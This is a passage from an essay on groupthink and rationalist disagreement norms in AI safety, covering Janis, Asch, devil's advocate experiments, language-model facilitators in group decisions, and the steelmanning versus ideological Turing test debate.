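# Rationalist norms for protecting dissent in AI safety

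## Groupthink and the rationalist norms of open disagreement

The rationalist community is a loose group of people and institutions that grew up around two blogs about clear thinking, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA) is a neighbouring movement whose members try to do the most good they can with the resources they have. These communities supplied much of the staff, funding and culture of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. That culture includes norms for disagreement, which hold that people should answer the best version of an opposing argument, say how sure they are, look for the claim that would change their mind, bet on their beliefs, and pay others to criticise them. The norms stem from a worry that intelligent people who like each other drift into agreement without noticing. The bad decisions that result are usually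 called groupthink.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis asked how an unusually gifted group of advisers had let President Kennedy go ahead with the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He read hundreds of documents on that decision, on the American failure to prepare for Pearl Harbor, and on the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He concluded that in each case the group's members had come to seek agreement instead of testing their options.

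Janis later developed this into a model, which Rose (2011) describes in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*. In the model, groupthink has three kinds of antecedent: a cohesive group, a stressful situation (an outside threat, a recent failure, a moral dilemma), and structural faults in the organisation. Janis named four such faults: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader is not impartial, its members are too alike, and it has no norms requiring methodical procedures for searching for information and testing options. The rationalist norms could most plausibly repair the last fault, because friends working on a frightening problem can adopt such procedures more easily than they can stop being friends or make the problem less frightening.

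Under these conditions Janis expected eight symptoms. Members believe the group is invulnerable and take its morality for granted. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They censor themselves, mistake silence for agreement and pressure anyone who voices doubt, and a few appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. Decisions then suffer because the group considers few alternatives (often only two), consults few experts and makes no plan for failure.

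The Bay of Pigs meetings illustrate how groupthink suppresses dissent. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser, put strong objections in a memorandum to President Kennedy but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone, yet he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately and never asked who else shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked each member for a vote but did not call on Schlesinger. At a birthday party, Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger not to press his objections because the President had made up his mind.

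Janis proposed nine remedies:

1. The leader asks every member to act as a critical evaluator, and accepts criticism of the leader's own judgement.
2. Leaders stay impartial at the start and keep their preferences to themselves.
3. Several outside groups, each under a different leader, work on the same question.
4. Members talk the matter over with trusted associates in their own units and report the reactions.
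5. Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the core members.
6. At least one member plays devil's advocate whenever the group weighs alternatives.
7. The group sets aside time to study warning signals from rivals and to write alternative scenarios of what those rivals intend.
8. The group splits now and then into subgroups, which meet separately and return to argue out their differences.
9. After a preliminary consensus, the group holds a "second-chance" meeting at which everyone voices any remaining doubts.

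Many of these came from groups that had done well, especially the one that handled the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had changed how his advisers worked, and they did far better with essentially the same people. This is a good argument for caring more about procedure than personality, but the theory's author chose the comparison, and Rose found that experimenters had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

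Janis also noticed that a group can have both dissenters and procedures without benefiting from either. President Johnson's advisers on Vietnam tolerated doubters who kept their doubts from outsiders and didn't challenge the group's fundamental assumptions. When one of them, Bill Moyers, arrived at a meeting, Johnson would say, "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Moyers's opposition was expected, and the bombing continued. At their Tuesday lunches, the same group chose bombing targets by weighing four factors, including the danger of heavy civilian casualties. Janis suspected, on evidence he called scant, that considering casualties made members feel morally justified in what they were doing. Moyers's case illustrates ritual dissent, which is disagreement that a group invites and even enjoys but that cannot change a belief or a decision.

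### Why doubters keep quiet

People keep doubts to themselves for different reasons, and a norm that deals with one reason may do nothing about another. They may fear disapproval, think the others know better, or hold back before anyone has applied pressure, out of loyalty or because the moment never seems right. Janis thought this last kind of self-censorship was typical of groupthink. He argued that people in a close group have less fear of being punished for speaking, but have absorbed the norm of unity and play down their misgivings even to themselves. This kind is also the hardest to detect, because the others take the silence for agreement.

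Solomon Asch's line experiments are the standard demonstration of how strongly people can be drawn to agree with a group. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) describes asking groups of seven to nine male students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one worked for the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The real subject sat near the end of the row and answered after hearing them. People judging such lines alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority gave wrong answers 36.8 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never gave way. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists tell this story, criticizes the usual account for omitting that roughly two thirds of the answers stayed independent.

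The size of the majority mattered much less than its unanimity. Against one opponent, subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time; against two, 13.6 per cent; against three, 31.8 per cent. Beyond three, the rate barely changed, even with fifteen opponents. But when Asch gave the subject one truthful partner, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. Even a lone dissenter who picked a line further off than the majority's choice reduced errors to 9 per cent.

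Then Asch had the truthful partner join the majority after six rounds. Errors rose back to about the level of subjects who had never had a partner. When the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, some of the protection lasted. So a dissenter protects other doubters mainly while the dissent continues, and openly joining the majority undoes more of that protection than leaving does.

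These experiments don't by themselves show why people yielded. Some of Asch's subjects quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right, some didn't want to spoil the results, and some took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect that they had to hide. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to pull the motives apart in 1955. They used "normative" for the influence of other people's expectations and "informational" for the influence of other people's answers as evidence, and they ran variations of Asch's set-up on 101 students:

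| Condition | Average errors in the majority's direction |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions, answering by button | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, with theatre tickets for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Face to face, after writing down one's own answer first | 1.67 |

Deutsch and Gerard offered tickets as a prize for accuracy, but errors doubled. The prize had turned strangers into a team, and nearly half of the subjects in that condition spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the others. Anonymity reduced errors less than one might expect, though many subjects hadn't realised they were anonymous. Errors fell by far the most when subjects wrote down their answers before hearing anyone else's, even on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away. An erasable pad, tested only with subjects separated by partitions, worked less well than a signed sheet.

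The basic effect has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. On political questions, which measurement can't settle, they found 38 per cent conformity. They also describe an earlier eyewitness experiment in which payment reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones. This weakens the hope that bets will keep people independent on questions as hard as the future of AI. Closeness also seems to increase conformity. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 study in which students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

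### From Overcoming Bias to AI safety

Rationalists were thinking about Asch's conformity experiments from early on. Sheon Han's *Rat Traps*, a critical essay on rationalist writing, traces the genre to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about cognitive biases and now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor, spun off the forum LessWrong in 2009. His essays from this period, known as the Sequences, became the community's foundational texts. Three of them, from the last week of December 2007, are about conformity.

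*Asch's Conformity Experiment* begins by conceding that going along with the group can be rational. If three honest people agree about what a diagram shows and a fourth sees something different, the fourth is probably mistaken. Yudkowsky cites Aumann's agreement theorem, which proves that ideal reasoners with the same starting assumptions and common knowledge of each other's probability estimates must have the same estimate. He advises the dissenter to report how the lines in the diagram look, then add that there is no reason to trust one pair of eyes over the rest, which gives the group the observation even if the speaker defers.

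Yudkowsky then argues that Asch's subjects were not deferring in this rational way, because fifteen witnesses ought to be much stronger evidence than three, yet conformity stops rising at about three. But many of the subjects suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first person to answer. This weakens the argument, because if the others were copying (an information cascade), the twelve extra answers would add almost no evidence. Two other findings in the essay support his claim better. Conformity drops when the group can't see a subject's answer, even though privacy doesn't change the evidence. It also drops when a dissenter gives a different wrong answer, which is no evidence for the right one.

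The other two essays are about the dissenter. *On Expressing Your Concerns* says that dissent can benefit the group but burdens the dissenter, who has to keep it up and may be wrong anyway. In the third essay, on lonely dissent, Yudkowsky distinguishes joining a rebellion from starting one. A pupil who comes to school in black is playing a kind of rebel that everyone recognises. Being the first to contradict everyone nearby feels more like coming in a clown suit, and people react with more bafflement than anger. Yudkowsky thought that people constantly fake this lonelier sort of courage, and he warned readers who enjoy being different to correct for it. In these terms, Johnson's "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" was playing a familiar kind of rebel.

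The norms reached AI safety largely because the same people spread both the norms and the arguments about AI. Yudkowsky had also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose early work on the dangers of advanced AI helped start the field. Many of the field's recruits therefore learned the arguments about AI and the norms for debating them from the same website. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught thinking techniques in workshops, and EA brought funders and careers advice. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the result as a single "epistemic community", sustained by web forums, career advising, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

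Critics call this community insular. In December 2025, Celia Ford, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, described a field whose funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities, a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* faulted a technical community for sounding the alarm about AI before building a coalition with broad appeal.

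### Five practices and their targets

Five practices carry most of the weight in the rationalist answer to conformity, and they aim at different parts of the problem.

- Steelmanning, or answering the strongest form of an opposing argument even if the opponent never gave it, is aimed at stereotypes of opponents and at the quick rebuttal that kills a doubt before anyone has examined it.
- Stating epistemic status, a note on how confident an author is and what that confidence rests on, is aimed at misplaced trust, where readers defer to a guess because it looks like knowledge.
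- Finding the crux, a claim such that learning it was false would change a person's mind, is aimed at disagreement that people air politely and then leave where it was.
- Betting and forecasting put money or a public record behind a belief, so that agreeing with one's friends has a price if the friends are wrong.
- Paying for criticism, through contests, bounties and commissioned reviews (often called red-teaming), is aimed at the cost that otherwise falls on whoever speaks up first.

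Some of these practices overlap with Janis's recommendations. Steelmanning resembles the critical evaluator's job, and a prize for criticism can bring in outside experts. But most of Janis's remedies are rules for a group making a decision, such as who speaks first, who chairs, and when to reopen the question. The rationalist practices are mostly habits for individuals who argue and write, often on a public forum where no decision has to be made. None of the five practices requires the head of a laboratory or grantmaking body to keep quiet at the start of a meeting or to hold a second meeting.

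People can also adopt rationalist habits as a matter of style. Han, who found rationalist blogs stimulating for years, thinks the epistemic-status note was a novel technique that became a cliché as fans copied it.

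## What experiments show about assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists have run many experiments on one of Janis's nine remedies, the devil's advocate. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent for decades, traces the role to the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. A devil's advocate supplies assigned dissent, which is disagreement from someone playing the part of objector, while sincere dissent comes from someone who holds the view.

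The difference between assigned and sincere dissent matters for the rationalist norms because several of them produce objections on demand. Someone who steelmans a view, for instance, often doesn't believe it. If assigned objections work as well as sincere ones, a community of people who mostly agree can assign members to argue the other side. Otherwise, it has to find people who really disagree and give them a reason to stay.

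### Which of Janis's antecedents predict groupthink

Janis chose and interpreted his own cases. In *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992) tested his model on historical decisions using a more standardised method, the Q-sort. A rater sorts a fixed set of statements about a group by how well each one describes it. Of Janis's three kinds of antecedent, structural and procedural faults predicted groupthink, but cohesion and a stressful situation did not.

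This is encouraging, since a group can change its procedures more easily than its friendships. But the category also covers biased leaders, isolation from outsiders and members who are too alike, so the result doesn't show that missing procedures alone cause the damage.

A careful process also does not guarantee a good outcome. Tetlock and colleagues saw many more signs of vigilance than of groupthink among the officials behind two American rescue operations, one for the crew of the ship Mayaguez in 1975 and one for the hostages in Iran in 1980. The Iran mission still failed, and eight servicemen died.

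Research that looks back at past groups has a further weakness. Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, used the Q-sort on the top teams of seven Fortune 500 companies. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, object that in studies like this people rate a group's dissent after the fact, so their own theories about why groups succeed may influence the ratings. For example, someone who knows that a company failed can easily come to see its board as timid. Experimenters avoid this problem by creating the dissent first and measuring its effects afterwards.

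### Devil's advocates compared with no opposition

*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decisions* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared three ways for a group to settle a business strategy. Some groups simply worked towards consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which part of the group drew up a plan, the rest criticised it, and the planners revised it until everyone could accept it. A third set used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics also had to build a rival plan on opposing assumptions.

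Both kinds of organised conflict led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together. This is a drawback of organised conflict, because people tend to drop a procedure they dislike or follow it without real effort.

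According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry Effects*, likewise report that earlier researchers found devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry better than "expert-based" approaches, which involve no organised conflict.

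Doing better than groups with no opposition is a fairly low bar for techniques such as devil's advocacy. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that these techniques may help by giving the discussion a structure, whatever the disagreement itself contributes. A group that adopts the whole procedure gets both the structure and the disagreement, so it doesn't need to know which one helps. But asking someone to "play devil's advocate for a minute" at the end of a meeting keeps only the role, and may leave out the part that helps.

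In a meta-analysis, De Dreu and Weingart found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse. Struggling teams may just have more to argue about, but the finding is a reason not to judge a group's health by how much its members argue.

### When listeners know that the objector is playing a part

Nemeth had doubted the devil's advocate technique for years before testing it. In the first experiment that Spirituality & Health describes, groups of four sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss compensation in a personal injury case. All the participants favoured a low award, below $150,000. The messages that appeared to come from other group members were pre-written. In some groups everybody seemed to agree, while in others one person seemed to argue for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that person to play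 devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used exactly the same arguments, word for word.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides evenly, while those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favour of the position they already held. At least in this set-up, devil's advocacy led people to defend their first opinion, although it is meant to make them more open to other views.

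Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, tested three versions of the devil's advocate role. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed objections from a script. Depending on the version, the others didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, knew that the advocate privately agreed with them, or knew that the advocate believed the objections. None of the three made a significant difference to the number or quality of the solutions that participants proposed afterwards. When the accomplice typed the same script as an ordinary dissenter, participants proposed more solutions and more creative ones.

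The advocate who believed the objections held the same view as the ordinary dissenter and used the same words, and everyone knew it. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to object, and that was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat someone playing a role differently, partly because they can't hope to change that person's position.

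Both experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and neither problem had a correct answer, so they don't show that sincere dissent leads to better decisions. The "sincere" dissent was also scripted, so the benefit came from listeners believing that the objector meant it. This suggests that a group can't keep the benefit for long once its members suspect that the objections are an exercise.

*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment on whether groups look mainly for information that supports the option they favour. The participants were 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all the members already favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups also had a devil's advocate. Genuine disagreement counteracted the bias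 more effectively than the devil's advocate did.

Nemeth accepts one near substitute for a real dissenter. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company where, after staff decide to buy a stock, someone must spend several days writing a long memo on why the decision is wrong, then defend it when questioned. This is Nemeth's own impression of one company, but the memo differs from ten minutes of role-play in ways that plausibly matter, since the writer has to do real work and colleagues have to engage with the result.

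### Evidence that only one member holds

A dissenter can also help a group by bringing facts into the discussion. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member knows some facts that the others don't. The facts that everyone knows point to a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling what each member knows.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. The best of four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the experimenters gave each student only part of the file. On paper, every student saw a best candidate with three points on each side and rivals with four good points and two bad. The students stated a preference, and the experimenters used these preferences to form groups that agreed or disagreed. Here is how 135 groups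 chose:

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had the complete file | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row shows that dissenters who were wrong still helped their groups find an answer that nobody had started with. Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for the others. Members of one unanimous group stated their preferences, noticed that they agreed and stopped without exchanging any information. The success rate did not depend on whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

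The jump from 7 to 26 per cent deserves some caution because it only just reached statistical significance, and most of the groups in which everyone was wrong at first stayed wrong. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in the original hidden-profile experiment in 1985. In that study, 12 per cent of the divided groups succeeded, against 24 per cent of the others. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement indirectly, through the information they handed out, and got the intended pattern of preferences in at most 15 of 57 groups.

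The pilot experiment also gave dissenters unusual power. Groups had to choose unanimously, so two members couldn't outvote the third. Outside the laboratory, De Dreu and West (2001), in *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation*, found that work teams with more dissent were more innovative only if their members took a large part in decisions.

### AI devil's advocates

Researchers have recently given the objector's role to language models. A model has no job or friendships to lose, so nobody suffers for raising the objection.

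In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task about hiring. In two thirds of the groups, a model followed the chat without access to the candidates' ratings. It summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too fast. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a model (33 per cent). They did so in 26 of the 46 groups where the model wrote to each member privately (57 per cent), and in the same number where it wrote to the whole group.

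That is a large improvement, but it is little evidence about devil's advocates in particular, because the experimenters never tested the three interventions separately. The members also started with information that favored different candidates, so these groups weren't suffering from early unanimity. The model also made groups more likely to agree on any candidate. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right one, so some of the gain may have come from winning over the last hold-out.

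Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a hierarchy. They divided 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", steered the seniors towards a cautious option and the junior towards a bold one, and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group made one decision without AI and one with a model that raised its own counterarguments. In half the groups, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own views.

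| Juniors' average ratings (out of 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

Juniors were happier when the model made its own arguments. One said it helped not to be the only person who stood out. But the relay, which the researchers had designed to protect juniors, left them feeling less safe. They watched the seniors dismiss their arguments, which no longer appeared to have a human author. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

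Overall, the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time, and the counterarguments left the outcomes largely unchanged. Only twelve juniors tried each version, and the tasks had no correct answer, so the seniors weren't necessarily wrong to hold firm. Even so, the juniors in the counterargument groups felt better about the process, although they had gained little or no influence in it.

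### Tolerated objectors in Johnson's White House

James Thomson saw something similar happen, with far higher stakes, as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House under Kennedy and Johnson. He left in 1966, and in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) he asked what had become of the government's experts and doubters while it escalated the war.

The more sensitive Vietnam became, the more completely harried senior generalists took over from specialists, and energetic "can-do guys" replaced experts who had grown pessimistic. The doubters who remained went through what Thomson called "the domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts, colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. From then on, they periodically asked him for his objections as the war escalated. Ball, Thomson assumed,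 felt good about having fought for what was right, and the others felt good about having given the case against escalation a full hearing. Bill Moyers, Johnson's "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", later played the same role. Thomson admitted to enjoying a minor version of it as a superior's "favorite dove".

Like the devil's advocate in Nemeth's experiment who believed the objections, Ball meant what he said and his colleagues knew it, but they had made objecting his role. If Nemeth is right, that role alone could have made them less inclined to reconsider when he spoke.

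Thomson also described how doubters silenced themselves, a pattern he called the effectiveness trap. Officials relied above all on a reputation for "effectiveness", which they lost if they objected too often. So they gave way on the current issue to keep their influence for later ones, and stayed in their jobs for the same reason. The trap is hard to escape because the reasoning is sensible each time, and the later issue on which they would use their influence may never arrive.

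The administration also assigned its doubters to public relations, because they understood the critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954 and had doubts about the war, spent three quarters of his time drafting replies to prominent critics and receiving delegations of angry clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

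This is one insider's account, and Thomson had reasons to regret his own part. He also conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. Nobody can rule that out, and any dissenter who stays inside an organisation and seems to achieve nothing could make the same defence.

### Four tests for telling a procedure from a ritual

This record suggests four questions to ask about any practice for protecting dissent.

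1. Does it lower the cost of dissent? Asch's subjects found it much easier to give the right answer when one other person did so. The AI relay made juniors feel less safe, even though nobody could trace the objections to them.
2. Does it bring out views or evidence that would otherwise have stayed hidden? In the pilot experiment disagreement did this. Ball's colleagues, on the other hand, already knew what he was going to say.
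3. Must someone with power answer? Listening politely isn't enough. The person has to give reasons or change course, as the planners did in the 1986 strategy experiment. Lee's seniors could ignore the model at no cost to themselves.
4. Does a belief or decision sometimes change?

The fourth question matters most, and the other three help explain why a practice passes or fails it. Devil's advocacy made groups less content in a 1986 experiment but still improved their recommendations, so a practice can work even if it is unpleasant. A practice that makes dissenters feel welcome but doesn't require anyone to answer them is more dangerous, because everyone involved has grounds to think it is working and the dissenters are the people least likely to complain.

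A good procedure for hearing dissent will change decisions only some of the time, because dissenters are often wrong. The Catholic Church abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, but it later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint. According to Spirituality & Health, the Church listened and decided that his argument was irrelevant. That single rejection doesn't show that the hearing was only a ritual. Judging a practice fairly would require several cases and some idea beforehand of what would count as a change.

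The second test is the hardest to apply in real life. Experimenters know which facts are hidden because they hid them, but an organisation that hears no new objections can't easily tell whether any existed.

### From laboratory groups to a research field

Like laboratory groups, AI safety researchers may all lean towards a conclusion that their combined evidence wouldn't support, because researchers in different organisations know different things, including unpublished results and failed experiments. A person who disagrees for bad reasons might still prompt the others to share what they know, as in the pilot experiment.

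The experiments differ from a research field in most other ways. The students choosing a pilot knew that a correct answer existed and that each of them held unique information, and they had to talk until they agreed. Researchers have no known correct answer to check against, and some of their disputes may stay open for years. They don't have to read an objection, let alone reach agreement with its author. Students who will never meet again also risk little by dissenting, while a researcher may need the same few funders and employers for an entire career. Córdova and colleagues say they don't know whether their results would hold in standing teams whose members know each other. On the other hand, a researcher who loses an argument can publish elsewhere or join another group, unlike an experimental subject.

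In AI safety, the experiments are a better guide for small groups with a decision to make, such as a grant committee or a laboratory's leadership, than for public forums. Such a group could require a written objection and a written reply before it decides. A public forum already has plenty of sincere dissenters, but no one there has the job of answering them.

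## Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

Rationalists have two well-known norms for answering people who disagree with them. Steelmanning means answering the strongest form of an opposing argument. It is named as the opposite of "strawmanning", which means attacking a weaker argument than the one the opponent made. The ideological Turing test (ITT) checks whether someone can state an opposing view so well that people who hold it think the speaker does too. People often recommend the two norms together, but they may affect a dissenter very differently.

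### How the norms work

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason for learning an opponent's case: "He who knows only his own side of the case knows little of that." He added that people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest, not only from their own teachers.

The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan quoted Mill's line when he proposed the ITT in *The Ideological Turing Test* (Bet On It, 2011). Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said that liberals could explain what conservatives think but conservatives couldn't do the reverse. Caplan suggested testing this by putting himself in a chat room with five liberals who have doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test with five libertarians. Caplan offered to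 bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

Charity is a vaguer norm. It usually means choosing the most reasonable reading of what somebody said, but people also use the word for steelmanning or just for being nice.

| Norm | Starting point | What the person does | Result | Who judges success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's demand | The opposing case, as believers make it | Learns it and tries to answer it | A better-tested opinion | The person doing it |
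| Charity | An unclear or odd statement | Picks the most reasonable reading | An interpretation | The person doing it, unless the speaker objects |
| Steelmanning | An argument with faults | Mends or replaces the faulty parts | A new argument | The person doing it |
| ITT | Whatever the person knows about the view | States it as a believer would | A statement that passes as genuine | People who hold the view |

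Only in the ITT do the people on the other side decide whether someone has understood them.

People often confuse steelmanning with a plainer practice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, advised critics to begin by restating their target's position clearly, vividly and fairly. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, points out that this rule requires critics to represent an argument accurately but not to improve it.

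### One argument, two versions

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on Twitter that it is a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance. Even among humans, LeCun said, the smartest don't dominate the rest, so people will remain in charge of machines that are cleverer than they are. A safety researcher might steelman this argument as follows:

> Intelligence alone doesn't make a system seek power. An AI becomes dangerous only if its developers give it long-term goals, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. The risk therefore depends on which goals we train into it, and we should work harder to get them right.

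An attempt at the ITT would look more like this:

> People want to dominate each other because we evolved in groups where rank mattered. That drive has nothing to do with intelligence, and machines won't have it unless we build it in. We'll start with crude prototypes, find out what goes wrong and fix it before anyone deploys them widely, as we do with every other technology. Arguing about the safety of human-level AI before anyone has a design for it is like arguing about airliner safety in 1890.

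The steelman is a decent argument, and many safety researchers would say it is better than LeCun's. But it includes the premise that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power, which they already accept and LeCun rejects. Its conclusion is that they should do more of the work they already do. A researcher could agree with all of it, feel they had given the sceptic's point a generous hearing, and never discuss whether engineers can find and fix dangerous faults by trial and error. The two sides disagree about that, since many people who worry about AI takeover think there may be no second try.

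A different steelman could have kept LeCun's claim about engineering and supported it better, since steelmanning doesn't require replacing the claim. But the steelmanner chooses which weaknesses to fix, and what looks like a weakness depends on what the steelmanner already believes.

### Bensinger against steelmanning, and Davis's reply

Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, accepts that steelmanning is useful for brainstorming but doesn't want it to be a standard part of arguments. Bensinger would rather people focus on learning about the subject, passing each other's ideological Turing tests (ITTs) and looking for cruxes. The main reason is that what somebody believes is a question of fact. If a listener replaces a mistaken belief with a better one, it becomes harder to notice the mistake, learn from it, or understand why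 the believer acts as they do. Bensinger thinks "charity" is worse still, because it conflates being friendly to people with having accurate beliefs about them.

Bensinger quotes two people whose arguments had often been steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky thought steelmanning was for when someone has heard only a garbled version of an idea, perhaps in the media, and doesn't know what an intelligent believer would say. In a discussion with a person one respects, he suggested granting their conclusion for a different reason and asking whether that is enough to move on. The other person may answer that it isn't, because the original reason matters later in the argument.

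Bensinger recommends a looser version of the ITT than Caplan's. The speaker must describe someone's beliefs and reasoning correctly but need not be able to imitate their jargon. This makes the test practical in ordinary conversation, where the dissenter can say whether a summary is right. However, the judging is no longer blind, and a polite dissenter may let a mediocre summary pass.

Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, thinks Bensinger has it backwards. Davis is usually much more interested in the world than in other people's models of it. Davis couldn't pass an ITT for believers in Islam or extrasensory perception, and doesn't have time to learn how. But while Davis learns nothing from rebutting a flawed criticism as it stands, a repaired version may reveal a real weakness. Programmers do this constantly when they accept a colleague's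 suggested change to their code with changes of their own, and nobody takes offence.

This is right about criticism of ideas, but the programming analogy makes steelmanning look more reliable than it is. A programmer can run the repaired code to see whether it works, but there is no comparable test for a repaired argument about AI takeover. Davis concedes that some people who think they are steelmanning make the argument worse, and says the ITT is then a crucial remedy, though still a niche one. But these people don't know they are making it worse, so if they try the ITT only when they suspect a misunderstanding, they will skip it when they need it.

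Davis's better argument is that critics shouldn't have to pass an ITT first, because that would make it harder for people to point out flaws. An economist or a civil servant may spot a real mistake in an argument about AI without having read the years of forum posts behind it. Bensinger doesn't propose an entry test for critics, but "you haven't understood our position" is an easy way to dismiss an outsider. It would protect dissent better to expect insiders to pass an ITT when they reply, especially insiders who control money or jobs.

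In a later review of the same essay, Davis complained that the community had reversed its position on steelmanning. In 2008 the rationalist writer Steven Kaas had advised people who care about truth to fix their opponents' arguments. By 2017 Yudkowsky was reminding people that "Eliezer and Holden" were both on record as saying that steelmanning people is bad. Davis objected that this was an appeal to two names. The objection is slightly unfair, since both men had given reasons. Still, a community worried about conformity should be uneasy if its rule for handling disagreement changed because two of its most prominent members disliked how others had used it on them.

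Another reviewer suggested that steelmanning is best for positions and the ITT for people, which removes much of the conflict between the two methods. Someone trying to work out whether AI takeover is likely should look for the best arguments on each side, whoever made them, while a reply to LeCun should address what he thinks.

### Whether a steelman is a straw man in disguise

Some critics go further than Bensinger. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) argues that a straw man is wrong because it dishonestly misrepresents someone, not because the resulting argument is weak. On this view, a critic who fairly reports a bad argument and then demolishes it has done nothing wrong, while a steelman is a misrepresentation too. The philosophers Aikin and Casey, in *Don't Feed the Trolls* (2014), call inappropriately strengthening an opponent's argument the "iron man" fallacy. The economics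 writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Against steelmanning*, repeats the blogger Ozymandias's 2016 warning that steelmanning can easily turn into strawmanning.

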